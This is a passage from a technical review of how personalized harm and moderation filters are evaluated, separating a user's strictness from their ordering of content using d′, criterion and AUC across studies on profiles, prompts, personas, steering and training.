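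A model can estimate a rater's average from their other ratings, so the drop in error from 0.75 to 0.66 could come largely from adjusting for how high or low each person rates overall. The survey answers may help in a similar way. For example, raters who said they consider toxic content a problem may well give higher ratings across the board. Jaggi and colleagues report only mean absolute error, which can improve just as readily from this kind of adjustment as from ordering the items more accurately.

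They also tried collaborative filtering, a method from recommender systems that learns a vector for each rater, much as HuBi-Medium does. It lowered the error by only 0.01 or 0.02 from a baseline of 0.81. HuBi-Medium had nearly 17 times as many labels per person on the Wikipedia comments, which may be why learned vectors helped more there. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in their data, models and metrics.

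### A profile of thresholds

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* replaces the learned vector with a readable profile. Each user has a threshold and a weight for each of ten kinds of harm, including insult, dehumanization and violence. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the profile and a comment, then decides whether to hide the comment. In one version it decides in a single step, and in another it plays several roles, such as a linguist and a sociologist, and combines their analyses.

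| Filter | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Universal | 61.8 |
| Personal profile, single step | 74.5 |
| Personal profile, several roles | 81.5 |

Personalization accounts for the 12.7-point gain between the first two rows. The researchers chose 100 test users from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to cover five levels of strictness about evenly, from very strict to very lenient. This makes sense if the aim is to serve unusual users, but it makes a shared threshold perform worse than it would for a typical group. The researchers did not test a filter with one fitted threshold per user, so the gain from having ten thresholds instead of one is unknown. Both personalized versions used the same profiles, so the last 7 points came from how the system analyzed comments.

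The system's errors suggest that even its strictness was set too high. It caught 750 of the 752 comments that users considered hateful but also flagged 311 of the 950 they didn't. This corresponds to a c of about −1.2, though the estimate is imprecise because it rests on two misses. The paper defends this balance on the grounds that exposure to harmful content hurts users more than overcautious filtering does. Still, the errors are lopsided for a filter fitted to each user's own labels. Slightly higher thresholds for everyone would probably have removed many false alarms while missing few additional hateful comments.

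The rule for updating profiles from feedback also mixes strictness with ordering. When a user flags a comment, the system checks all ten kinds of harm and lowers every threshold that is above the comment's severity for that kind. If a new user with all thresholds at 0.5 flags a comment with a severity of 0.9 for insult and 0.1 for violence, the insult threshold stays at 0.5 because the comment already exceeded it, but the violence threshold falls to about 0.38. Flagging insults therefore makes the filter stricter about violence. When a user leaves a comment visible, the system raises only the thresholds that the comment clearly exceeded, so this feedback affects only the kinds of harm the user tolerated.

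The weights are not very personal either. They measure how much the severity of each kind of harm varied among the comments a user saw, whether or not the user flagged them. Two people who labeled the same comments in opposite ways would get the same weights.

In a separate test, both personalized versions beat the universal filter after two labels per user. Two labels reveal little about how someone ranks ten kinds of harm. The paper attributes the early lead to a weak universal filter, whose profile was an average over all the users.

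### Value profiles and examples on PluriHarms

Another option is to put a user's past labels in a large language model's prompt, which requires no training. Li and colleagues tested this on the PluriHarms ratings, in which 100 people each judged the same 150 requests to an AI assistant. For each rater, the models could use the ratings of 100 requests to predict those of the other 50, with the same split for everyone.

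In one method, the model received all 100 requests with the rater's own ratings. In another, GPT-4.1 turned these into a value profile, a list of the general values and beliefs that seemed to explain the ratings, and then predicted new ratings from the profile alone. As a control, the researchers repeated both methods with ratings averaged over all raters. The table gives the mean absolute error for GPT-4.1, where 0.01 is one point on the 100-point scale.

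| What GPT-4.1 received | This rater's ratings | Averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Value profile | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| 100 rated examples | 0.196 | 0.254 |

With no examples or profile, the error was 0.263. Averaged ratings hardly improved on this, so almost all of the gain came from the individual's own ratings. All 13 language models that received examples did better with the rater's own ratings than with averaged ones. GPT-5's error was 0.195, barely lower than GPT-4.1's, which suggests that a more capable model doesn't get much more out of the same examples.

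SafetyAnalyst, a specialized safety model, lists the harmful actions and effects that could follow from answering a request and computes a weighted sum of them. Its error also fell, from 0.361 with weights fitted to averaged ratings to 0.311 with weights fitted to each rater. Personal weights can reorder requests, as in HuBi-Medium. But the personalized SafetyAnalyst was still less accurate than GPT-4.1 was with no information about the rater.

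Mean absolute error also penalizes models for how they use the scale. A label of 0 or 1 is far from any rating in the middle of the scale, even if the model correctly separates the more harmful requests from the less harmful ones. The yes-or-no labels of WildGuard, a moderation model, had an error of 0.403, worse than the 0.386 for random guesses. Its probabilities had a lower error of 0.364.

This may be why examples beat value profiles. Li and colleagues conclude that the profiles don't fully capture what drives a person's judgments. They may well be right, but the instructions for writing a profile specified general values that apply beyond the requests shown. A profile might include the fact that the rater puts child safety above access to information, but not that the rater's average is 35 or that they rarely go above 80. The examples contain both facts. Adding the rater's average and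 range to each profile would show how much of the gap this information explains.

### What an offset baseline or a rank correlation would show

Li and colleagues report only mean absolute error, which fell from 0.254 to 0.196. They don't report an offset-only baseline or a correlation within each rater's ratings, either of which would help explain the drop.

An offset-only baseline would need no new model. For each rater, it would take the median difference between the rater's ratings and GPT-4.1's predictions without examples on the 100 labeled requests, then add that difference to the predictions for the other 50. If this brought the error close to 0.196, the examples would have taught the model little beyond how strict the rater is. A stronger baseline would fit an increasing curve from predictions to ratings, which also captures how the rater uses the scale but still can't change how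 the requests are ranked.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gain from using a rater's own examples a personal offset could explain. If errors follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times their standard deviation, so errors of 0.254 and 0.196 correspond to standard deviations of 0.318 and 0.246. The squares of these standard deviations differ by 0.041, which is the square of 0.20. So if raters' offsets had a standard deviation of 20 points on the 100-point scale, correcting them would account for the entire gain. If it were 12 points, correcting them would lower the error only to about 0.235, a third of the gain.

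Averaging each rater's rank correlation over the 50 held-out requests would measure ordering directly. The comparison with averaged examples is important here too, because examples of any kind might help a model order requests better for everyone.

| Error of the offset-only baseline | Rank correlation with the rater's own examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.196 | No higher than without examples | The model learned strictness |
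| Near 0.25 | No higher than without examples | The model learned how the rater uses the scale |
| Near 0.25 | Higher, but no higher than with averaged examples | The model learned a better shared ordering, and perhaps the rater's use of the scale |
| Near 0.25 | Higher than with averaged examples | The model learned a personal ordering |

One result in the study's appendix suggests that the model may have learned more than each rater's overall strictness. When it received only 10 or 20 of a rater's examples, it did better with those most similar to the new request than with random ones, though this advantage had disappeared by 50 examples. If the model were estimating only strictness, random examples should have worked just as well. Similar examples had no consistent advantage with averaged ratings, so the benefit seems to come from something specific to the rater. The rater might have a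 personal view of that kind of request, which would affect ordering. But similar requests also tend to be about equally harmful, so the examples may instead show how the rater uses that part of the scale.

Inconsistent ratings limit what any of these methods can achieve. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the inconsistency of PluriHarms raters varied more between kinds of harm (variance 0.036) than between people (0.008). Neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted it. A developer therefore can't expect to find a small group of unreliable users and remove them. A model may also predict the same user well on one kind of harm and poorly on another, which an average over all requests would hide.

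Another check is to give the model the wrong user's information. *Beyond a Global Norm* does this for generated text. Each user has a profile of sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, and the researchers measured whether a method reduced toxicity most in the categories that user was especially sensitive to. They then assigned the profiles to random users to find the score expected by chance. The method with the largest drop in error, 47%, was among the least personalized.

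The researchers subtracted the average over all users from each category. This separates personal changes from changes that affect everyone, but it does not separate strictness from ordering. A user who is more sensitive than average to all six categories by the same amount will still match a method that reduces everything more for that user. Also subtracting each user's own average over the six categories would remove overall strictness.

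The same idea would work on PluriHarms if the model received examples from another rater with nearly the same average and spread of ratings, rather than from a random person. If its predictions got worse, the model must have been using more from the original rater's examples than that rater's strictness and use of the scale.

### Adding and removing categories

Users of a language model filter can also change what it looks for by writing an instruction or adding a few labeled examples to the prompt. A user might ask the filter to hide spoilers for a television series as well as abuse, or to stop hiding profanity. Unlike a request to be stricter, these requests change which texts count as harmful.

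In a hypothetical set of 100 texts, 10 are abusive, 10 are spoilers and 80 are neither. Before the instruction, the filter scores all abusive texts above the rest and gives spoilers the same score as ordinary texts. After the instruction, it scores spoilers as high as abuse.

| | AUC if only abuse is harmful | AUC if abuse and spoilers are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 1.00 | 0.75 |
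| After the instruction | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Changing the threshold could not have moved the spoilers above 80 other texts, so adding a category is the clearest case of a filter learning a user's ordering. But an evaluator has to score both versions on the same labels. Scoring the old filter on the old labels and the new filter on the new ones gives an AUC of 1.00 both times, which hides the change.

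F1 can mislead in the opposite direction because it tends to rise with the share of harmful texts, and the new category doubles that share.

A filter may hide more spoilers only because it has become more likely to flag any text, so the share of spoilers hidden is not enough to judge the change. Removing a category raises the same problem. Suppose a filter flags 90% of profane texts and 90% of threats, and a user adds some profane texts to the prompt with the label "benign". If the filter then flags only 10% of profane texts, the change looks like a success. But if it also flags only 60% of threats, the examples have made it more lenient about everything, and the user has lost protection they wanted to keep. A fair test therefore has to include the categories the user left alone, with both harmful and benign texts in each.

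Even a filter that passes this test has learned only which kinds of content the user wants to hide. A user who asks it to hide spoilers hasn't specified whether the plot summary in an official trailer counts as one. For borderline cases within a category, the filter still needs the user's labels.

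## What system prompts, steering and training change in a language model

A request to hide spoilers specifies which texts a language model should treat differently, but many instructions are vaguer. A developer might tell a model to be careful, describe the user to it, alter its internal activations or train it further. Each of these can change how well the model separates harmful from benign requests, how readily it refuses, or both. A few experiments have measured both, but most scored every model against a single set of labels for all users. They therefore show what a change to a model tends to affect, but not whether it brings the model closer to a particular person's judgments.

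### System prompts

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before a conversation and that applies throughout it. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 of them, in eight families that each give the model a different priority. The "refuse" prompts put preventing harm first, and the "answer" prompts put direct help first. Other families instruct the model, for example, to ask clarifying questions or offer safe alternatives. Each family has prompts at three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only name the priority, explicit ones also specify when it applies, and the clearest add instructions for doubtful cases.

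Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models on requests from two benchmarks: HarmBench, which collects harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. The full set has 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. Each model received the same requests under every system prompt. They computed d′ and c for each combination of model, family and clarity, then calculated each factor's partial η², the share of variation it explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

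| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The choice of model mattered most for both discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c), and the prompt affected the criterion much more than discrimination. Mean c was 0.302 under refuse prompts and 0.553 under answer prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily under the refuse prompts. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily, lowering c from 0.506 to 0.363, while mean d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

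These shifts are modest. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, moving from the answer prompts' criterion to the refuse prompts' criterion would raise refusals from 74% to 81% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones.

Prompt family had some effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 under "answer" prompts, 2.28 under "clarify" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts. Part of this difference may come from counting clarifying questions as non-refusals. Clarify prompts raised the share of clarifying responses to 47%, from 32% under the other families. Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, for a d′ of 2.49. If a new prompt turns a random quarter of its refusals into questions, the rates become 60% and 3.75%, and d′ falls to 2.03, even though the model still withholds an answer on exactly the same requests.

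The labels are also unreliable. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the responses into refusals, clarifications, safe help and other classes without seeing the requests. One human rater checked 105 of the final labels and agreed with 69% of them. Most of the disagreements were about safe help, where the automated labels matched only 5 of the 27 responses that the rater put in this class. d′ and c depend only on whether a response counts as a refusal, but the rater disagreed with the automated labels about that at least 10 times.

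To save money, the study collected answers to only 28 to 30 XSTest requests under each prompt from its three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The 28 requests that all 13 models answered include just 8 unsafe ones, so a single borderline request can change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. I would not rank the frontier models on these numbers. The main result comes from the other ten models, which answered all 850 requests. Among them, prompt family had a partial η² of 0.063 for d′ and 0.360 for c.

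For personalization, the bigger limitation is that none of the 72 prompts contains anything about a user. An instruction to put safety first gives no basis for ranking a profane joke above mockery of a religion, or the reverse. A prompt that states what a user objects to could well change the ranking. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), one of the few studies of people writing such prompts, 37 non-programmers created moderation filters by labeling examples, writing rules or prompting a language model. Prompting performed best, but participants had trouble refining their filters with all three methods, and some added examples or rule-like text to their prompts.

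### Personas

A persona prompt tells a model to judge as a certain kind of person would. A developer who knows a user's religion or politics but has no labels can use one to personalize a filter with little effort. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested persona prompts on roughly 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups, such as Muslims and women. A short persona named only an identity, either the group the text was about or a contrasting one (e.g. a Catholic for texts about Muslims). For a detailed persona, the system looked up terms from the text on Wikipedia, then invented a character with a biography and opinions.

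Gajewska and colleagues report false positive and false negative rates, which are enough to calculate d′ and c. The table gives averages over the six groups for Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with the study's macro F1.

| Prompt | d′ | c | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Short persona, group in the text | 1.53 | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| Short persona, contrasting group | 1.48 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
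| Detailed persona, group in the text | 1.63 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Detailed persona, contrasting group | 1.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Naming any identity made the model more reluctant to flag texts about each of the six groups, while detailed personas made it more willing on average. Gajewska and colleagues conclude that detailed personas detect hate speech better than short ones. Their F1 is higher, but mostly because the model flags more texts. When the persona belongs to the group the text is about, lowering the threshold c from 1.01 to 0.61 with no change in d′ would raise balanced accuracy from 0.68 to 0.74, and the higher d′ adds only about 0.01 more. Detailed personas hardly changed d′ compared with no persona.

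With roughly 100 hateful and 100 harmless texts per group, the d′ for a single group has a standard error of about 0.25, so the small differences in average d′ could easily be due to chance. A more serious problem is that the labels come from crowd workers. A persona that perfectly reproduced a Muslim reader's judgments would get a lower d′ wherever that reader disagreed with them. These results can therefore show that a persona changed how readily the model flags texts, but not whether the persona resembles the people it describes.

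Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, did the same with politics. They had models answer a political questionnaire in the role of each of 200,000 invented characters, then kept the most extreme characters from each corner of the political map. In these roles, three text models judged 10,000 statements for hate speech. The study gives precision, hit rates and the share of statements flagged, from which the false alarm rate follows. If a model flags a share s of the statements with precision q and hit rate H, then

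p = qs/H and F = s(1 − q)/(1 − p)

where p is the share of statements that are hateful, here about 22%. The table compares right-wing authoritarian personas with left-wing libertarian ones.

| Model | d′, right | d′, left | c, right | c, left | Accuracy, right | Accuracy, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.62 | 1.69 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.814 | 0.803 |
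| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.49 | 1.69 | 0.11 | −0.13 | 0.789 | 0.779 |

All three models flagged statements more readily with left-wing personas. In the two smaller models, d′ was nearly the same for left-wing and right-wing personas, but in Llama-3.1-70B it was 0.20 higher for the left-wing ones, a difference nearly as large as the one in c. Accuracy would be misleading here, because it was a point lower for the left-wing personas despite their higher d′. Most of the statements are harmless, so the extra false alarms outnumbered the extra hits. Some of the gap in d′ might come from averaging error rates over many personas, which would lower d′ more for the right-wing personas if they varied more in strictness.

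Civelli and colleagues also found that, on hateful statements about political groups, personas tended to defend their own side and play down hatred of the other. No single threshold can produce this change, because personas with opposite leanings, like Ana and Ben, must rank some of the statements differently. Every statement in this test was hateful, so the false alarm rate and d′ can't be calculated.

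Real people with those traits may not differ in the same way. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) compared people of different personality types, as classified by the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, with models told to adopt those types. Among people, the "feeling" types labeled more content as hateful. In the models, the "thinking" and "judging" traits increased confidence that a text was hateful, and personas generally had stronger effects on the models than personality had on people. A developer who used such a persona to personalize a filter might move its threshold in the wrong direction for the user.

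### Profiles of real annotators

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, came closer to testing personalization because they used real annotators' profiles and compared each prediction with that annotator's own label. They prompted nine language models and trained four, using three datasets of offensive or unsafe content. One version of the prompt contained only the text, another added the annotator's demographic profile, and a third also had the model reason about how someone with that profile might react.

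The profiles made almost no difference for individual annotators. With prompted models, balanced accuracy was 0.587 without a profile, 0.589 with one and 0.588 with added reasoning. Training didn't help either, with scores of 0.583, 0.580 and 0.565. F1 for prompted models rose slightly, from 0.410 to 0.426 with reasoning. Since balanced accuracy hardly changed, a shift in the threshold is one plausible explanation, but Wang and colleagues don't report the hit and false alarm rates needed to check this.

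The same profiles looked much more useful after averaging. When Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions for all annotators of a text and compared the result with the average label, the rank correlation rose from 0.434 to 0.543 with profiles and reasoning. They explain this by splitting each person's judgment into three parts:

judgment = what people in general think + what is typical of the person's demographic group + what is peculiar to the person

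If the third part has variance σ² and is independent between people, its contribution to an average over n people has variance σ²/n. Averaging over 80 annotators nearly removes it, which makes a small demographic effect visible. But a filter for one user has n = 1, so the variance stays at σ². In these datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text, so a demographic profile leaves out most of what separates one user from the next.

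Even the gain for averages may not come entirely from demographic information. A model given only the text gets the same prompt for every annotator, so averaging its answers just repeats one yes or no. Adding different profiles varies the answers, and their average is a finer score.

### Why criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable

A model's criterion (c) of, say, 0.5 on one benchmark can't be used to correct for its bias everywhere, because c is measured from the midpoint between harmful and benign scores, and that midpoint depends on the texts in the benchmark.

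Suppose a filter flags every text that scores above 5, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. On a benchmark of easy cases, benign texts average 3 and harmful ones 6. The midpoint is 4.5, so c is 0.5 and the filter appears biased against flagging. On a benchmark with more provocative texts, the averages are 4.5 and 6.5. The midpoint is 5.5, so c is −0.5 and the same filter appears biased toward flagging. A change in c can therefore be attributed to the filter only when the texts and labels stay the same.

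Dong and colleagues built a benchmark called FLIPACT to get around this. It concerns when to act rather than what is harmful. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier suits a very dry room but not a dangerously wet one. A simple rule computes how strong the case for acting is. If the state is v, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by m, the evidence for using the tool is

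E = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has v = −2, and the humidifier adds 2, so E is 2 and the right answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room v is 3, E is −2 and the answer is no. Because every model faces the same scale with the same zero, Dong and colleagues can fit a curve to a model's answers:

P(yes) = σ(a(E − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity and corresponds to d′. The crossing point τ is the criterion, the amount of evidence at which the model outputs yes half the time. A positive τ means the model requires more evidence for a yes than the rule does.

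Among 18 models, those with steeper slopes also had a higher d′ on three of four existing benchmarks about when to act. But τ had a correlation of −0.01 with c on the tool-calling benchmark When2Call, and no consistent relation with c elsewhere. A harm filter has no equivalent of the FLIPACT rule, since nobody can compute how harmful an insult is from first principles. A developer has to measure a filter's criterion on the kind of content the user will see.

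### Steering a model's activations

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called activations. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs. Its weights stay the same:

h → h + λw

Here h is the activation vector, w is a direction and λ sets the strength. Dong and colleagues found w by training a simple classifier on a model's activations to predict whether the model was about to answer yes or no on FLIPACT.

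Steering may act like a user offset. If the rest of the model computed a weighted sum v·h + b, adding λw to the hidden state h would change the result by λ(v·w), the same constant for every prompt. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so experiments are needed to test whether the change is still the same for every prompt.

On When2Call, steering moved the criterion, c, toward calling a tool in all five of the main models that Dong and colleagues studied. The shift was largest in Mistral-Small-24B, where c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. That model called a tool on 55% of examples, up from 37%, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points. In gemma-2-9b, which tended not to call tools, c fell from 0.78 to 0.59 and accuracy barely changed.

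The way steering strengths were chosen weakens the evidence that steering leaves discrimination unchanged. For each model, the researchers considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, then picked the one that lowered c most, so they couldn't have found a large change in d′. Steering also didn't work reliably. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly toward acting, but only 4 passed both control tests. One test compared the steering direction with random directions, and the other removed its overlap with known directions for refusal, sycophancy and engagement.

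### Training on a steered copy

To make the shift permanent, Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. Training adjusts the original model's weights, through a small add-on called an adapter, until its answer probabilities without steering match those of the steered copy. This training doesn't use the correct answers, so the model can't learn from it which actions are warranted.

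The criterion shifted, with little sign of a change in discrimination. In Qwen3-8B, τ fell from 2.33 to −2.11, and the slope did not change significantly in any of the four models. Two of the slopes were too uncertain to rule out a modest change, but there was stronger evidence from five other benchmarks, where Dong and colleagues could compute AUC from the models' answer probabilities. AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value for every model. In all 23 pairs of model and benchmark that they scored, c moved toward acting.

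Such a shift raised balanced accuracy by up to six points for models that had been too reluctant on a benchmark. For models that were already too eager, balanced accuracy mostly fell by up to four points or stayed about the same, and in one case it fell by about ten. A developer therefore needs some labels from the target task to know which direction to shift the model. Dong and colleagues tried choosing the direction and strength of steering from 50 labeled examples of each benchmark, and only one of 25 combinations of model and benchmark got worse. But on benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score did as well in 19 of 20 cases. For a filter that answers yes or no, steering along such a direction may offer little that an ordinary user offset doesn't.

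A shift in the criterion can also reflect a preference for a word. A filter that answers "yes" more often to "Is this text harmful?" may be stricter about harm, or it may just say "yes" more often to any question. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing their questions, such as by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. Most of the shift from training on steered copies changed sign when the questions were reversed, so on FLIPACT it was largely a preference for "yes". That preference doesn't explain the whole shift, which also appeared on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, where it was larger than the shift from a copy that merely favored "yes". Someone testing a harm filter could check for the same preference by asking both "Is this harmful?" and "Is this acceptable?"

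### Training on labels

Dong and colleagues trained the same four models on FLIPACT's correct answers and tested them on questions about situations and tools that were not in the training data.

| Model | Slope before | Slope, steered copy | Slope, correct labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy, steered copy | Accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
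| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Training on a user's labels raised every model's slope by 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, compared with an accuracy gain of 2 to 5 points for a steered copy. It also moved the criterion. In Qwen3-8B, τ went from 2.33 to −0.02, almost exactly the value given by the rule. Both changes are desirable, and a gain in accuracy after such training will usually reflect both.

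The improvement in discrimination was limited to FLIPACT. On other benchmarks about when to act, d′ rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels changed d′ by similar amounts.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a worse failure to generalize. Models were trained to tell whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. One training run mixed 1,994 correctly labeled news texts into 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on short chat messages it ranked human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. The features that mark AI writing in news seem to mark human writing in chats. Harm filters could have the same problem. Profanity might signal abuse in a user's work email but friendliness in their group chat, so labels from one could make the filter less accurate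 in the other.

Developers' own training can also raise or lower discrimination. Laubrock compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants made from them. The assistants' d′ on the authorship task was 0.34 lower on average, but they were much better than several of the base models at judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true.

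A new version of a model can therefore shift a filter's threshold, which a user can move back, or also change its discrimination, which moving the threshold won't undo. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has an example of each. It tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out, counting a justified abstention as a hit. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, so the newer model mainly became more willing to act. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and c from 0.13 to 0.47. Moving the threshold back would restore the older DeepSeek model's behavior fairly well, but GPT-5.5 would still separate the tasks better than GPT-5.4.

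### Temperature

Some settings that seem to control only the threshold also change discrimination. One is temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A model converts scores for possible next words into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Before collecting data, Cacioli registered the prediction that changing the temperature would work like a change of criterion in a psychology experiment.

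The prediction failed in the study of how well models' probabilities separate their own right and wrong answers to factual questions. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from about −2.88 to about −1.40, but it also raised AUC by between 0.071 and 0.146, depending on the model and dataset. The models did not become more knowledgeable; in Llama-3's base model, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changed which answers the models gave, and so which cases counted as right or wrong. It also spread out the probabilities in a way that separated the two groups better. The study covers three small models and no harm judgments.

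The effect of temperature on a harm filter depends on how the filter produces its verdict. If the model answers with a single word, its score is the log-odds of "harmful" over "benign", and temperature divides this score by a constant, which leaves AUC unchanged. But if the filter picks the word at random according to the probabilities, a higher temperature makes its decisions noisier. Suppose every harmful text has log-odds of 2 and every benign text −2. At a temperature of 1, the filter flags 88% of harmful texts and 12% of benign ones, for a d′ of 2.36. At a temperature of 2, it flags 73% and 27%, and d′ falls to 1.23. Always choosing the likelier word avoids this noise. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, temperature can change the reasoning, which may change the scores in any direction.

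### Telling a model how often to say yes

A developer who knows how strict a user is could say so in the prompt, for example by stating that this person flags about one message in five. Laubrock tested a similar instruction in the authorship study by telling models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

The higher figure made the models more inclined to answer "AI". The criterion, c, moved by an average of 1.19 across 72 comparisons. It moved in the expected direction in 48 of them and did not move in the other 24, where the models gave nearly all texts the same answer whatever the prompt stated. Discrimination, d′, also changed by an average of 0.14, rising in some comparisons and falling in others, and the change was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28. Only 14 comparisons had enough variation in the models' answers for a proper test. In those, c moved reliably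 in all 14 and d′ in 3. The instruction therefore mostly affected the criterion, but it also had some effect on discrimination.

One likely reason d′ changed is that the instruction affected some texts more than others. For an ideal judge, going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16, which adds ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds of every text and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the base models, the shift was nearly uniform across texts but too small, between 0.18 and 1.40. In five of the six finished assistants, it was too large, between 3.67 and 10.93, and varied considerably from text to text, which can change their ranking.

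The wording also mattered. When the sentence named the share of human texts first instead of the share of AI texts, the shift in the finished Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Swapping the order of the two answers in the question moved c by 0.78 on average across the models. A developer who tells an assistant that a user flags 20% of messages should therefore expect a different flag rate. It would be better to measure the assistant's flag rate on messages that user has labeled and correct the threshold directly.

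## How to test whether a personalized filter discriminates better

A personalized model that matches its user's labels more often than a shared model does may have learned only how strict the user is. To check for this, a developer can compare four systems on labels held back from training. In the table, a profile is any information about the user that the model is given, such as past labels, a learned vector or a written description.

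| System | Input | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shared filter | Text | Same for everyone |
| Shared filter with personal thresholds | Text | Fitted to each user |
| Personalized filter | Text and the user's profile | Fitted to each user |
| Personalized filter with swapped profiles | Text and another user's profile | Fitted to each user |

A personalized filter must have a higher per-user AUC than the shared filter with personal thresholds to show that it discriminates better. The improvement can be attributed to knowing the user only if the AUC falls when the same model is given another user's profile. Suppose the average per-user AUC is 0.80 for the shared filter, 0.86 for the personalized filter, and 0.85 for the personalized filter with swapped profiles. The personalized filter orders texts better than the shared one, but most of the gain remains with a stranger's profile, so it must have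 another source, such as extra training or the presence of labeled examples of any kind.

Both versions of the shared filter have the same per-user AUC, because a threshold doesn't change the ranking. Their decisions differ, so the developer should also compare all four systems on misses and false alarms, weighted by how bad each error is for the user. That comparison shows how much of the practical benefit comes from personal thresholds alone.

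### Running the comparison

1. Have each user label texts that the developer chose without looking at any filter's decisions. If users label only what a filter flagged, nobody can count the harmful texts it missed.
2. Split each user's labels into three parts: one for the profile, one for fitting the threshold and one for testing. Keep near-duplicates of a text in the same part.
3. Train the shared model on the same labels as the personalized one, leaving out only the information about users.
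4. Score every test text with all the systems, and compute AUC within each user's own labels.
5. For each user, subtract one system's AUC from the other's, then average the differences. Report separately how many users flagged everything or nothing, since they have no AUC.
6. Repeat the training several times with different random seeds.

Testing a filter on the labels used to fit it can produce an advantage that doesn't hold on new data. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares a single threshold with an arrangement of three in a filter placed in front of a small language model. When both were tuned and tested on the same 970 prompts, the three thresholds did slightly better, but that advantage did not appear consistently on held-out prompts.

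The third step matters because a model trained with profiles may do badly without them. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, had a language model sort news articles into categories using six earlier articles from the user's history. When they removed the history only at test time, accuracy fell by nearly 5 percentage points. But a model trained without histories was only 2.3 points less accurate than the personalized one. The rest of the drop came from removing an input that the model had learned to rely on.

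A single training run isn't enough. In the same study, repeating one run with the same seed changed accuracy by one point because of small numerical differences in training.

### Choosing which profile to swap in

Giving the model a random user's profile is easy, but the swap can change other things besides the user. In the news study, a random user's history usually covered different topics, which explained much of the drop in performance.

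| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and text | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The user's own history beat a random user's by 10 points, but beat a history assembled from other people's articles on the same topics by only about 1 point. A random user's history was also much worse than no history. A large gap between own and swapped profiles may therefore mostly show that wrong profiles make performance worse, so the test also needs a comparison with the shared model.

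With harm labels, a simple way to keep topics constant is to have all users label the same texts for their profiles. Li and colleagues recruited 100 raters who all judged the same requests, so swapping two raters' examples would change only the ratings. If the two raters differ only in strictness, the swap may shift all the model's scores, but a uniform shift won't affect per-user AUC.

If users labeled different texts, the developer has to match profiles by content. *Less Is Personal* (2026) does this one record at a time, replacing a record with another user's record on similar content. It then checks how similar the matched records are and whether the matching procedure alone can produce an apparent effect.

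If two users rank texts in the same order, swapping their profiles will not lower AUC, even if the model uses profiles well. A developer could therefore test each user with several other users' profiles and check whether AUC falls further when the two users disagree more about which texts are worse.

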